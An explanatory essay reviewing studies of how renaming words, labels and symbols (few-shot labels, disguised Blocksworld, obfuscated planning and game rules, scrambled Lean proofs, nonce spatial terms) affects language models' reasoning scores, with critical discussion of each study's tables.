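SemEval's organisers treat content effects as a limitation that leaves models open to spurious correlations and biased decisions. People often need to reason from a hypothesis they reject. A scientist may derive an absurd consequence from a theory to refute it, and a lawyer may argue from the other side's version of events. Someone who judges an argument invalid because its conclusion is absurd can do neither. Accepting invalid arguments for true conclusions is also harmful, because it increases confidence without new evidence.

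Other researchers have argued that using beliefs is part of reasoning well. Oaksford and Chater (1994) treated Wason's task as a choice of what to investigate. To find out whether all ravens are black, it makes sense to look at ravens, and perhaps at black things, but hardly at everything that isn't black. If the properties in a rule are rare, the popular choice of A and 4 is a sensible way to gather information. The usual objection is that Wason's rule concerns only the four cards on the table, and the back of the 4 cannot show it to be false. But people may well be applying a habit that normally works elsewhere.

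A similar defence applies to syllogisms. Suppose that 80 per cent of the arguments someone meets with believable conclusions are valid, but only 20 per cent of those with unbelievable ones, and that the person's own check of the logic is right 75 per cent of the time. If the check says that an argument with an unbelievable conclusion is valid, the probability that it really is valid is

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) ≈ 0.43

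so it is better to reject the argument. If the check were right 95 per cent of the time, the probability would be 0.83, and the person should trust it. On this view, a reasoner should depend less on belief as its logic becomes more reliable, which fits the smaller content effects that Bertolazzi and colleagues found with written reasoning. They also suggest that models mix up validity and plausibility because most valid arguments in their training texts have true premises.

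The defence explains why models rely on belief, but it doesn't make their answers correct. Bertolazzi and colleagues told their models to say "valid" if the conclusion logically follows from the premises, and arguments with plausible conclusions were valid as often as those with implausible ones. Plausibility therefore gave no information about validity, and a model that relied on it misjudged arguments it could otherwise have got right.

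It is less clear that a model has made an error when the answer key is open to dispute. Ozeki and colleagues counted it as a mistake when GPT-4o denied that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". In the key, "can choose to" means "may", but GPT-4o interpreted it as meaning that the matter is optional, as most people would. They also count "You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie" as invalid because it sounds wrong to people, although it is valid in the standard logic of obligation. Kartáč and colleagues found similar problems in the SemEval data. In that key, "It is not true that any flower is a plant" means that no flower is a plant, while their system interpreted it as meaning that some flowers are not. They attribute six of the system's ten errors in the main English test to differences of this kind between traditional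 and modern logic.

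## Whether the model recognises a familiar task under new names

Familiar words can bring in beliefs about cats or cigarettes, and they can also reveal what kind of problem a model has been given. If the model saw that kind of problem in training, it can then use what it learned, such as the usual answers or a standard method. Testers replace the words partly to prevent this, which works only if the model can't recognise the problem from what is left.

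### Labels without a meaning

A *few-shot prompt* contains several solved examples followed by a new question. For restaurant reviews, the examples might pair "The soup was cold" with "negative" and "We stayed until midnight" with "positive". The model's weights don't change, so it can only learn from these examples while reading the prompt. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished two ways of using the examples. In *task recognition*, a model gathers from the reviews and the label words that it should judge sentiment, then relies on what it already knows about sentiment. In *task learning*, it works out from the pairs which label goes with which kind of text. Changing the labels helps to separate the two:

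| Labels in the examples | What can help the model |
|---|---|
| Correct words | Recognition and learning |
| Words assigned at random | Recognition only |
| Arbitrary symbols, assigned consistently | Learning |
| Correct words, swapped | Learning helps, but the meaning of the words misleads |

Pan and colleagues tested the first three kinds on 16 datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. They assigned symbols afresh for every prompt, because pretrained models tend to associate even "0" with "negative". With random labels, accuracy hardly depended on model size or the number of examples. Even then, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing with eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, but large ones improved with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models they tested did as well with symbols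 as with the correct words.

Wei and colleagues (2023) also tested models on examples with swapped labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the swapped examples would score below 50 per cent. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, while small models barely changed their answers. Training on tasks phrased as instructions made Google's PaLM models better at learning unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar" but worse at following swapped labels.

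Both papers concluded that learning a new mapping requires a large model. Models with three or four billion parameters can now do it too, and Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three of them do so:

1. As the model reads an example, attention units in its middle layers attach the class of the sentence, such as complaint or compliment, to the label that follows.
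2. At the new sentence, the model computes that sentence's class.
3. Attention units in the upper layers compare this class with the ones stored at the labels and copy the label that matches.

To test this account, Gao and Gao replaced one example sentence and measured the *margin*, which is the log probability of the right label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 means that the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the other. Substituting a sentence of the opposite class lowered the margin by 2.87, but substituting a different sentence of the same class and length changed it by only 0.08. For the purpose of answering, the model stores only the class of each example.

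The model learns from the prompt that "foo" goes with pleasant evenings, but it learned what makes an evening pleasant during pretraining. Arbitrary labels therefore hide only the names of familiar classes. Pan and colleagues had suggested that what looks like learning a new mapping might be an advanced form of task recognition.

### How much the label words contribute

Gao and Gao also posed the same prompts with natural labels such as "animal" and "food", with those words swapped, and with "foo" and "bar". Suppose that the examples contribute an amount R to the margin and the meaning of the words an amount P. The margin is then R + P with natural labels and R − P with swapped ones, so R is half the sum of the two margins and P half the difference. They found these values for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3:

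| Parameters | Natural words | Swapped words | "foo" and "bar" | Examples (R) | Word meaning (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 0.32 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 2.43 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The larger models follow swapped labels better because R grows faster than P, not because they ignore what the words mean.

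In the table, replacing the natural words with "foo" and "bar" lowers the 4-billion model's margin by 3.78. The lost meaning accounts for 2.52 of this natural-symbolic gap. The other third arises because the examples have less effect when the labels are arbitrary (1.62, compared with 2.87). Gao and Gao found that many more attention units help copy a word like "animal" to the output than help copy an arbitrary token. Attributing the whole gap to task recognition would therefore overestimate the effect of recognition by about half.

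The small margins for swapped words may explain why studies of small models disagree. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct eight examples with swapped sentiment labels. The model followed the swapped labels in 52 and 53 per cent of its answers on two collections of film reviews, and Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts cannot override the meaning of labels in models of this size. (The paper's main measure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is no evidence for this, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, and no answer can match both.) But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion parameters learned swapped labels on some tasks. When R and P nearly cancel out, the choice of task or a few more examples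 could easily decide the result.

A model can answer "foo" because it has learned which labels are allowed, without learning which input each label belongs to. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small models eight examples labelled with a shuffled mixture of five nonsense words, then asked about a dog. Four models gave the five words a combined probability of 42 to 67 per cent, and "dog" less than 0.2 per cent. Liu treats this as a failure, but a person who had just read eight nonsense labels might well answer with another one. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that one set of attention units identifies the possible labels and a largely different set chooses the right one. A tester should therefore compare the model's score with the score expected from choosing among the symbols at random, because answering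 with any of the symbols is much easier than choosing the right one.

The number of examples per label also affects the results. When no label appeared twice in the prompt, Qwen3-4B answered with one of the labels only 10 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B did so 67 per cent of the time. Gao and Gao traced this to a signal in the network that indicates whether any label has been repeated. A test with one example of each label could therefore make a model look unable to learn a mapping that it would learn from two examples of each.

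### Blocksworld in disguise

Planning problems allow a much more thorough replacement, because the prompt can state every rule. In Blocksworld, an old test problem in artificial intelligence, a hand moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. This is the action of picking up a block in both versions:

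| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up x | Attack x |
| Must be true before | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | Province x, planet x, harmony |
| Becomes true | The hand is holding x | Pain x |
| Becomes false | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | Province x, planet x, harmony |

Suppose the facts are province a, province b, planet a, planet b and harmony, and the goal is for a to crave b. Attacking a removes province a, planet a and harmony, and adds pain a. The rules in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) allow the action "overcome a from b" when pain a and province b are true. This action makes a crave b, which solves the problem. In ordinary words, the solver has picked up block a and stacked it on block b.

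A classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions, works in the same way. It keeps a list of the facts that are true, finds the actions whose conditions are all on the list, and works out the list that each action would produce. It uses names only to check whether they match. If every name changes consistently, each state and plan in the original has exactly one counterpart in the disguised version. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in the same time under either set of names.

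*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that language models before OpenAI's o1-preview solved at most a few per cent of the Mystery problems, which are ordinary planning problems with disguised names. o1-preview, an early *reasoning model* (one trained to write out long reasoning before it answers), solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. In Logistics, where vehicles deliver packages, it solved 94 per cent with the normal names and 52 per cent with disguised ones.

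Placeholders such as "attack" and "pain" keep their ordinary meanings, which can cause failures unrelated to planning. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, a safety filter stopped Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer to the disguised problem and rated it a medium risk for dangerous content. But o1-preview did even worse, at 37.3 per cent, when random strings replaced the misleading words, so those words were not the only difficulty.

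### Planning with random names

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in total, so that no model could have memorised the solutions. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some plans need more than a thousand steps.

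Each model got one attempt per task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the rules and the task in PDDL, the standard formal notation for planning, along with worked examples from two other domains. A program called VAL then checked every plan. For the obfuscated version, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, objects and predicates (the properties and relations that the rules mention) with random strings. Both versions are in PDDL, so translating English into formal notation can't explain a difference in score.

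| Model | Tasks solved, standard names | Tasks solved, random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | n/a |

The best of three classical planners, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 tasks with either set of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it with the standard names and nearly equalled it with random strings, although it used far more computing power. These results do not fit the claim that language models can plan only with the help of familiar words, though that claim was reasonable when the models solved a few per cent of the Mystery problems.

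### What the model recognised

Random strings did not always conceal the domain. Google's models show their reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often worked out which domain it was dealing with. It might notice, for example, that something moves around a grid and pushes other things, and conclude that this is the puzzle game Sokoban. It consistently identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four. (The published prompt for the standard tasks gives the name of the domain. The obfuscated prompts presumably hid it, or the model would hardly have missed four of them.)

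The next table shows the number of tasks solved with standard names and then with random ones, out of 45 in each domain.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
| Sokoban | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 |
| Transport (vehicles deliver packages) | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 |
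| **Four domains that Gemini identified** | 104 → 97 | 73 → 43 | 50 → 12 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 |
| Miconic (a lift carries passengers) | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers (vehicles explore a planet) | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 |
| **Four domains that Gemini did not identify** | 141 → 134 | 132 → 109 | 107 → 81 |

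Gemini 3.1 Pro lost a net seven tasks in each group. If its success under random names depended on identifying the domain, it should have lost far more in the second group. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the model does more than recall known domains, and for those four domains the evidence is good. The net figure for the first group is less informative because a gain of four tasks in Transport offsets a loss of eleven in the other three domains. The model attempted each task only once, so that gain may well be due to chance.

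The tasks were new, so a model that recognises a domain can recall a method but still has to produce a plan it has never seen. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. This makes plans longer than necessary, but any valid plan counted.

Results from the other two models suggest that recall may still matter in the first group. GPT-5 lost 41 per cent of its solved tasks there and 17 per cent in the second group, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 76 and 24 per cent. Perhaps the usual names help a model recall the usual method, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less because it could identify the domain without them. But the domains in the first group may also be harder to plan in with unfamiliar names. Checking how often GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 recognised each domain would help decide between these explanations.

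### Longer reasoning

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Its small loss in accuracy therefore understates how much the original names had helped. A model with a lower token limit might have lost more accuracy, and some of Gemini's failures may have come from reaching its limit.

Some of the extra length probably comes from the new names themselves, since a random string takes more tokens than a word like "drive". Counting reasoning steps instead of tokens would show whether the model had more to work out.

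Longer reasoning can also let a model learn the new names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied the reasoning model QwQ-32B on 300 four-block puzzles, each under 15 different namings. It suggests that reasoning models succeed partly because they build new internal representations of the problem as they reason. The model would then treat "attack" like "pick up" for the length of the puzzle. A model could do this with rules it had never seen before, so it is different from recognising Blocksworld.

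### Renaming the same tasks step by step

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, on 40 Blocksworld tasks, replacing a growing share of the action and predicate names with codes such as act1 and pred5. Using the same tasks throughout avoids a misleading comparison between two sets, one of which might be harder. The length of each task's shortest plan, the paper's measure of structural difficulty, stays the same when the names change.

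| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| All | 40.0% |

The model never refused to answer. It made more and more mistakes in its actions, either writing them in the wrong form or choosing ones whose conditions were not met. With 40 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide (52 to 80 per cent with the original names, 26 to 55 per cent with none of them), so the small rise at the end is not evidence of a real improvement.

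An unpaired comparison in the same paper shows why this design matters. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30 per cent of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35 per cent of the renamed ones, but the two sets were generated separately, so the difference doesn't show that the codes made planning slightly easier.

Debnath and colleagues also showed that a program can estimate structural difficulty without using the meaning of the names. For each goal not yet achieved, the program uses a standard formula to count how many rounds of actions would be needed if no action ever made a fact false, then adds up the counts. Ranking tasks by this total gave almost the same order as ranking them by the length of their shortest plans, with an average correlation of 0.93 over three domains, where 1 would be a perfect match. The estimate worked equally well for ordinary and renamed Blocksworld, whereas the language model's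 results also depended on the names.

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop of 27.5 points to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary. That could mean that the model no longer recognised the task, couldn't apply everyday knowledge (such as that a held block isn't on the table) or had trouble keeping track of the codes. Some failures may have occurred because the model did recognise the task, since a plan that used an original name like "stack" instead of its code counted as a failure. The printed prompt for the renamed version also contains the comment "Blocks planning domain". If the model saw this comment during the experiment, the original names were not completely hidden, and the drop may understate the effect of hiding them.

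### Arithmetic without its names

*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) applies the same idea to mathematical proof. The Natural Number Game is a set of exercises in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Players start from basic rules about zero and "the next number" (the *Peano axioms*) and prove facts such as a + b = b + a. Li took 68 problems from the game and scrambled the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems. The resulting Obfuscated Natural Number Game supplies every rule and earlier theorem that a proof needs.

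Li used six noise levels λ from 0 to 1, replacing each character with probability λ^2.5 (0, 2, 10, 28, 57 and 100 per cent) and making some insertions and deletions. At the lowest level above zero, about 95 per cent of three-letter names like "add" would have no letter replaced, so that level hardly tests how models perform without familiar names. Five models attempted each problem five times at every level, and Lean checked the proofs.

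Li then tested whether each model's average scores differed significantly between the six levels. They did for GPT-4o (p = 0.024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.0001), but not for GPT-5 (p = 0.086), DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.16) or DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (p = 0.31). All five models took significantly longer to answer when the names were scrambled, which fits Gemini's longer reasoning on planning tasks.

Li concludes that the three reasoning models maintained the same accuracy, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there is none, and GPT-5's p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The test also ignores the order of the levels, so it doesn't specifically measure a decline from real names to random ones. Partly scrambled names sometimes lowered scores more than completely random ones, which Li suggests is because half-recognisable names distract a model. The drop in accuracy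 from real names to completely random ones, reported with an uncertainty interval, would be more informative than the p-values.

### The structure is still there

Suppose that someone renames the two rules that define addition in the game:

- xk a w = a
- xk a (mj b) = mj (xk a b)

Here w stands for zero, mj for "the next number after" and xk for addition. Under the rules, a plus zero is a, and a plus the next number after b is the next number after a + b. Anyone who has seen this definition before can recognise it from the pattern. The operation can't be multiplication, because multiplying by zero gives zero, so the first rule would end in w. Blocksworld is just as distinctive, with four actions and five kinds of fact. Three kinds concern one object, one concerns two objects, and one, the empty hand, concerns none.

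In Li's experiment, no model referred to Peano's axioms or translated the names back into their originals, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro explicitly identified half of the planning domains. Recognition therefore seems to depend on the model and the problem. A model may also use a familiar method without naming it, so written reasoning that doesn't mention the original task is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise it.

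A structure-preserving replacement has to keep every relation that the solution uses. Those relations make the problem recognisable, so better random strings would not prevent the model from recognising it. Ruling out recognition requires changing the structure, for example by writing new puzzles or, as Li proposes, new systems of axioms. The result is a different problem, so its score can't be compared directly with the score on the original.

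Whether recognition should count against a model depends on what the test is meant to measure. A test of general problem-solving should reward it, because mathematicians often make progress by noticing that an unfamiliar problem is a known one in a different form. If the test is meant to measure reasoning from the stated rules alone, recognition should not be rewarded, so a tester could rename Blocksworld and also allow only three blocks on the table at a time. A model that remembered the standard strategy and tried to put every block on the table would then fail on larger problems, while one that followed the stated rules could still succeed.

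## How the choice of replacement symbols affects the score

In Blocksworld, the action of picking up a block can be renamed "attack", "act1" or "tltezi" without changing the problem, but models often do much better with one set of names than with another. A replacement can make a task harder because it keeps an unwanted meaning, looks too much like the other replacements, splits into many tokens, or has to be decoded before the model can work on the problem.

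### Thirty-five games under new names

In General Game Playing, a program receives the rules of a game only when play begins, so nobody can tailor it to that game in advance. The rules are written in a logical notation called the Game Description Language, in which (location pacman 5 3), for example, puts Pac-Man at coordinates (5, 3). A few keywords, such as "legal" and "next", have fixed meanings, but whoever describes the game can choose all the other names freely.

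Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the full rules of 35 games and a sequence of five moves for each. The models had to list every fact that holds after the last move. The researchers then repeated the test with three kinds of new names:

| Original | Placeholder | Dictionary words | Random string |
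|---|---|---|---|
| cell | term12 | openvessel | AoinIj6 |
| opponent | term14 | calmcompass | Uivv5E |

The next table gives the percentage of final states that were exactly right, followed by the average overlap with the right state. Overlap is the number of facts in both the model's state and the right state, divided by the number in either. If the right state has four facts and a model lists three of them plus a wrong one, the overlap is 3/5, or 60 per cent.

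| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 / 86.5 | 64.3 / 89.8 | 58.3 / 82.2 | 52.3 / 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 / 84.3 | 41.1 / 82.2 | 42.7 / 78.3 | 31.3 / 77.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 / 68.8 | 7.9 / 34.5 | 8.3 / 29.8 | 1.4 / 23.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 / 49.3 | 5.9 / 33.6 | 1.0 / 29.2 | 0.1 / 26.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for exact states is 9 points lower with random strings than with natural language, 15 points lower with placeholders and 21 points lower with dictionary words. A tester who tried only one kind of replacement could have reported any of these drops as the effect of losing familiar words.

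Świechowski and colleagues rank random strings as the easiest replacement and dictionary words as the hardest, and call the overall decline mild. Random strings give the highest overlap for every model. But on exact states, placeholders score slightly higher than random strings for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, and the difference between the two is not statistically significant for any model. Dictionary words give the fewest exact states for all four models.

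"Mild" fairly describes the losses only for the Gemini models, and perhaps only for Pro. GPT-OSS 120B lost about 80 per cent of its exact answers with random strings or placeholders, and 96 per cent with dictionary words. *CodeCrash* (2025), which tests models on code containing misleading text, reports declines both in points and as a share of the original score. Here, the choice between these measures greatly affects how the models compare. With random strings, GPT-OSS lost 31 points, or 80 per cent of its original score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 9 points, or 12 per cent.

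Llama 3.3 70B got few answers right even with the original names, so the lack of a significant decline doesn't show that it handles new names well. Nearly all of its 5.9 per cent score with random strings comes from two versions of a large tic-tac-toe game, in which it got every state right. It got only about half of those states right with the original names.

The scores with original names also include failures unrelated to reasoning. In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30 per cent of the states exactly right and scored zero overlap on the rest. Świechowski and colleagues report that the model recognised the relevant facts but repeatedly misplaced brackets, and answers that their program couldn't read scored zero. These errors may help explain why the model's average overlap was higher with random strings than with the original names.

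The researchers suggest that dictionary words were the hardest because models get confused when a word's ordinary meaning conflicts with the rules. But "openvessel" doesn't obviously conflict with the rules for a cell, and it is a long compound that models have rarely seen. The researchers also used only one set of replacement names of each kind, and each original name received the same replacement in every game, so one awkward choice could lower the scores of several related games.

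This may have happened with Othello, since three of the 35 games are versions of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the exact state in 45 to 70 per cent of attempts at these versions with random strings, but in at most 5 per cent with dictionary words. The three games account for 40 per cent of the model's total difference between the two kinds of name, although the significance tests treat them as independent.

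When placeholders replace the original names, much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss in score seems to occur once, perhaps when the model misreads a rule, rather than building up with each move. The gap between the two scores does grow, from 8.9 points after one move to 18.1 after ten, and the researchers suggest that the model has more trouble keeping track of symbols over long sequences. But the score with placeholders is 90 per cent of the score with original names after one move and still 74 per cent after ten. If every further move had reduced it by another tenth, only about 35 per cent would be left after ten moves.

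### One puzzle, many namings

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* gives a better idea of how much depends on the particular words. It tested QwQ-32B on Blocksworld puzzles under 15 namings, and later under five more. With the ordinary names, the model solved 96 per cent. These are nine of the other results:

| New names for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Solved |
|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |
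| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

Even if each percentage came from only 100 puzzles, chance would rarely move it by more than about nine points, so chance does not explain the difference between 5 and 48 per cent. Both sets of names consist of ordinary English words.

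The researchers' explanation is that words that belong together are harder to detach from their usual meanings. "Plant" and "harvest", unlike "whisper" and "entangle", suggest an order of events that has nothing to do with blocks. The gardening, legal and open-and-close words fit this explanation. The cooking words fit it less well, because they form an equally coherent set and the model did about as well with them as with nonce words.

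The problem with the naming that begins with "release" is probably simpler: its words are used for the opposite of their ordinary meanings. The researchers describe its actions as physical manipulation verbs, but "release" means picking a block up and "grasp" means putting it down. Similarly, a clear block is "occupied" and an empty hand is "crowded". If the ordinary meanings influence a model even slightly, they will push it towards the opposite of what is intended.

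The model did worse with nonce words than with several sets of real words, so removing a misleading meaning is evidently not enough to make a task easy.

The model did best with random strings because it recognised the task as Blocksworld, which the strings were meant to prevent. It translated them back into the usual actions and used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers suspect that some version of the disguised puzzles was in its training data. They did not see it recognise the task under the other namings. By contrast, o1-preview did worse with random strings than with the misleading words of Mystery Blocksworld, so no ranking of replacement types is likely to hold for all models.

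Some of the low scores may also be due to the token limit. The researchers stopped the model at 24,576 tokens, not far above the length of a typical successful solution, so a naming scheme that made it reason for longer could make it fail puzzles it would otherwise have solved.

### How a model adapts to new names

The same study looked for the adaptation inside the model. Its authors compared the activations for the same action under different names, such as "attack" and "illuminate", which both stand for picking up a block. These grew more alike as the reasoning went on, until about 7,000 tokens. The researchers then tested whether this change helps the model to solve puzzles:

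1. They took 40 puzzles that the model had solved and recorded its activations around the 7,000-token point, wherever the text mentioned an action or a fact. Averaging the mentions gave one list of numbers, or vector, for each action.
2. From each vector they subtracted the average for all the actions. What remains is what distinguishes picking up, say, from the other three.
3. They also averaged the vectors for each action across the namings. This should cancel out anything specific to "attack" or "illuminate" and leave what the words have in common.
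4. They took the beginnings of the model's reasoning on 100 other puzzles. Between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they replaced the activations h at each mention of an action or fact with a mixture, ⅔h + ⅓v, where v is the matching vector. They rescaled the result to the original length of h.
5. They let the model finish and compared its accuracy with that of an undisturbed run. As a control, they injected random vectors of a similar size.

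At layer 20, vectors averaged across namings raised accuracy by 1.8 points, and vectors from the same naming raised it by 1.6. Random vectors lowered it by 0.4. The gain reached 11 points under the naming that begins with "attack", but that figure comes from the best of four layers.

The refined vectors probably help, but their effect is small compared with the differences between namings. The researchers injected vectors into eight layers and reported significance tests for four of them, with both kinds of refined vector. The average change was positive in all eight results, but only three were statistically significant, in one-sided tests with no correction for the number of tests. In a separate experiment, subtracting the refined vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones.

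Injecting random vectors into the first ten or so layers also improved accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that the noise disrupts the words' ordinary meanings, which fits the idea that those meanings interfere with the task.

A model can adapt to new names without being trained to reason. When researchers gave QwQ-32B's reasoning to its base model, the base model's activations changed in much the same way. A reasoning model contributes a long text in which the new names keep appearing. A test that requires an immediate answer gives a model little opportunity to adapt. In the game experiment, models had to output only the final state. Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before it answers, but Llama 3.3 70B had to work out the effect of five moves without writing anything down.

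### Replacements that form a sentence

Words that are harmless on their own can mislead when combined. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models addition problems in which other symbols replaced the digits and signs. Every prompt included a complete key. In one prompt, "what" is 3, "is" is 4, "the" is 8, "capital" is 2, "of" is 5 and "France" is the plus sign. Under the full key, 34825 + 6071 = becomes "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The right answer is 40896, written "is answer the studio ,", so a model that answers "Paris" has responded to the apparent question instead of doing the addition.

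The same five additions appeared with five kinds of symbols, ten times each. The table gives the percentage of correct sums.

| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letter strings | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unconnected words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Words that form a statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Words that form a broad request | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
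| Words that form a question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

Replacing letter strings with unconnected words lowered the score little or not at all. The score fell a lot only when the words together formed a request. A tester who checks each replacement separately for an unwanted meaning could easily miss this, because "capital" and "France" are harmless on their own.

The models rarely answered the question instead of doing the sum. DeepSeek-R1 did so 10 per cent of the time, o1 did so 6 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o never did. Yet GPT-4o got most of the sums in the last row wrong, so the sentence can interfere with a calculation even when the model attempts it.

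De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models have no genuine reasoning abilities. Their own results for o1 and DeepSeek-V3 hardly support such a general claim, since both models translated and added correctly in nearly every case. They also tested only five sentences of each kind, and asking about each one ten times doesn't show how the models would do on other sentences. The figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are identical in four of the five rows, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

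### Similar names and unfamiliar notation

Placeholders such as term12 and term13 carry almost no misleading meaning, but they are easy to confuse because they look alike. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that this similarity is why random strings did better than placeholders in their game experiment. The idea is plausible, because Lazić and colleagues found that some small models did worse when two long names began the same way. But the difference in the game experiment could be due to chance. A direct test would use random strings of equal length in both conditions, differing by one character in one condition and by every character in the other.

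Random strings are easy to tell apart, but a model usually has to copy several tokens for each one. Shorter strings require less copying, though a very short one may be a word or an abbreviation. Counting the tokens in each version before the test would at least show whether one set of names makes the prompts much longer than another.

Formal notation removes familiar grammar as well as familiar words, and a model may have seen too little of it in training. Abi Akl and colleagues found that the small models they tested judged syllogisms better in English than in first-order logic. They also tested five other formal notations, using a program to convert the logical formulas so that each notation expressed the same arguments. Without extra training, accuracy in these five notations was between 59 and 68 per cent. The test had only 191 arguments, so most of the differences within that range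 could be due to chance.

After training on another collection of logic problems, the models' score rose from 66 to 80 per cent in a notation called CLIF but slipped from 59 to 58 per cent in a more abstract one called TFL+. The arguments in the test were the same, so a single score in CLIF would have reflected the models' experience with CLIF as much as their ability to reason logically. When the models received the English text alongside the first-order formulas, they scored 89 per cent without the extra training, nearly as high as with English alone.

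### When the test becomes a vocabulary lesson

Replacing the words for relations can change the task completely if the prompt doesn't define the new words. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) uses generated stories about the positions of objects on a grid. A one-step story might say that XU is to the lower right of XJX, and the model then has to give the relation between them. Longer stories require the model to combine several such statements. With eight possible answers, guessing would be right about 12.5 per cent of the time.

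In one version, nonce words replace the directions, and the sentence becomes "XU is to the absol voure of XJX". The prompt contains five solved examples, each told in the invented language and then again in English, but no glossary. A solver has to compare the sentences and work out something like this:

| Direction | Invented words |
|---|---|
| Up | eliam, picited |
| Down | absol, meanion |
| Left | unclust, imach |
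| Right | voure, writent |

The table below gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Steps | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, invented | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 37 | 99 | 51 |
| 2 | 60 | 14 | 83 | 38 |
| 5 | 29 | 14 | 65 | 34 |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 52 | 26 |

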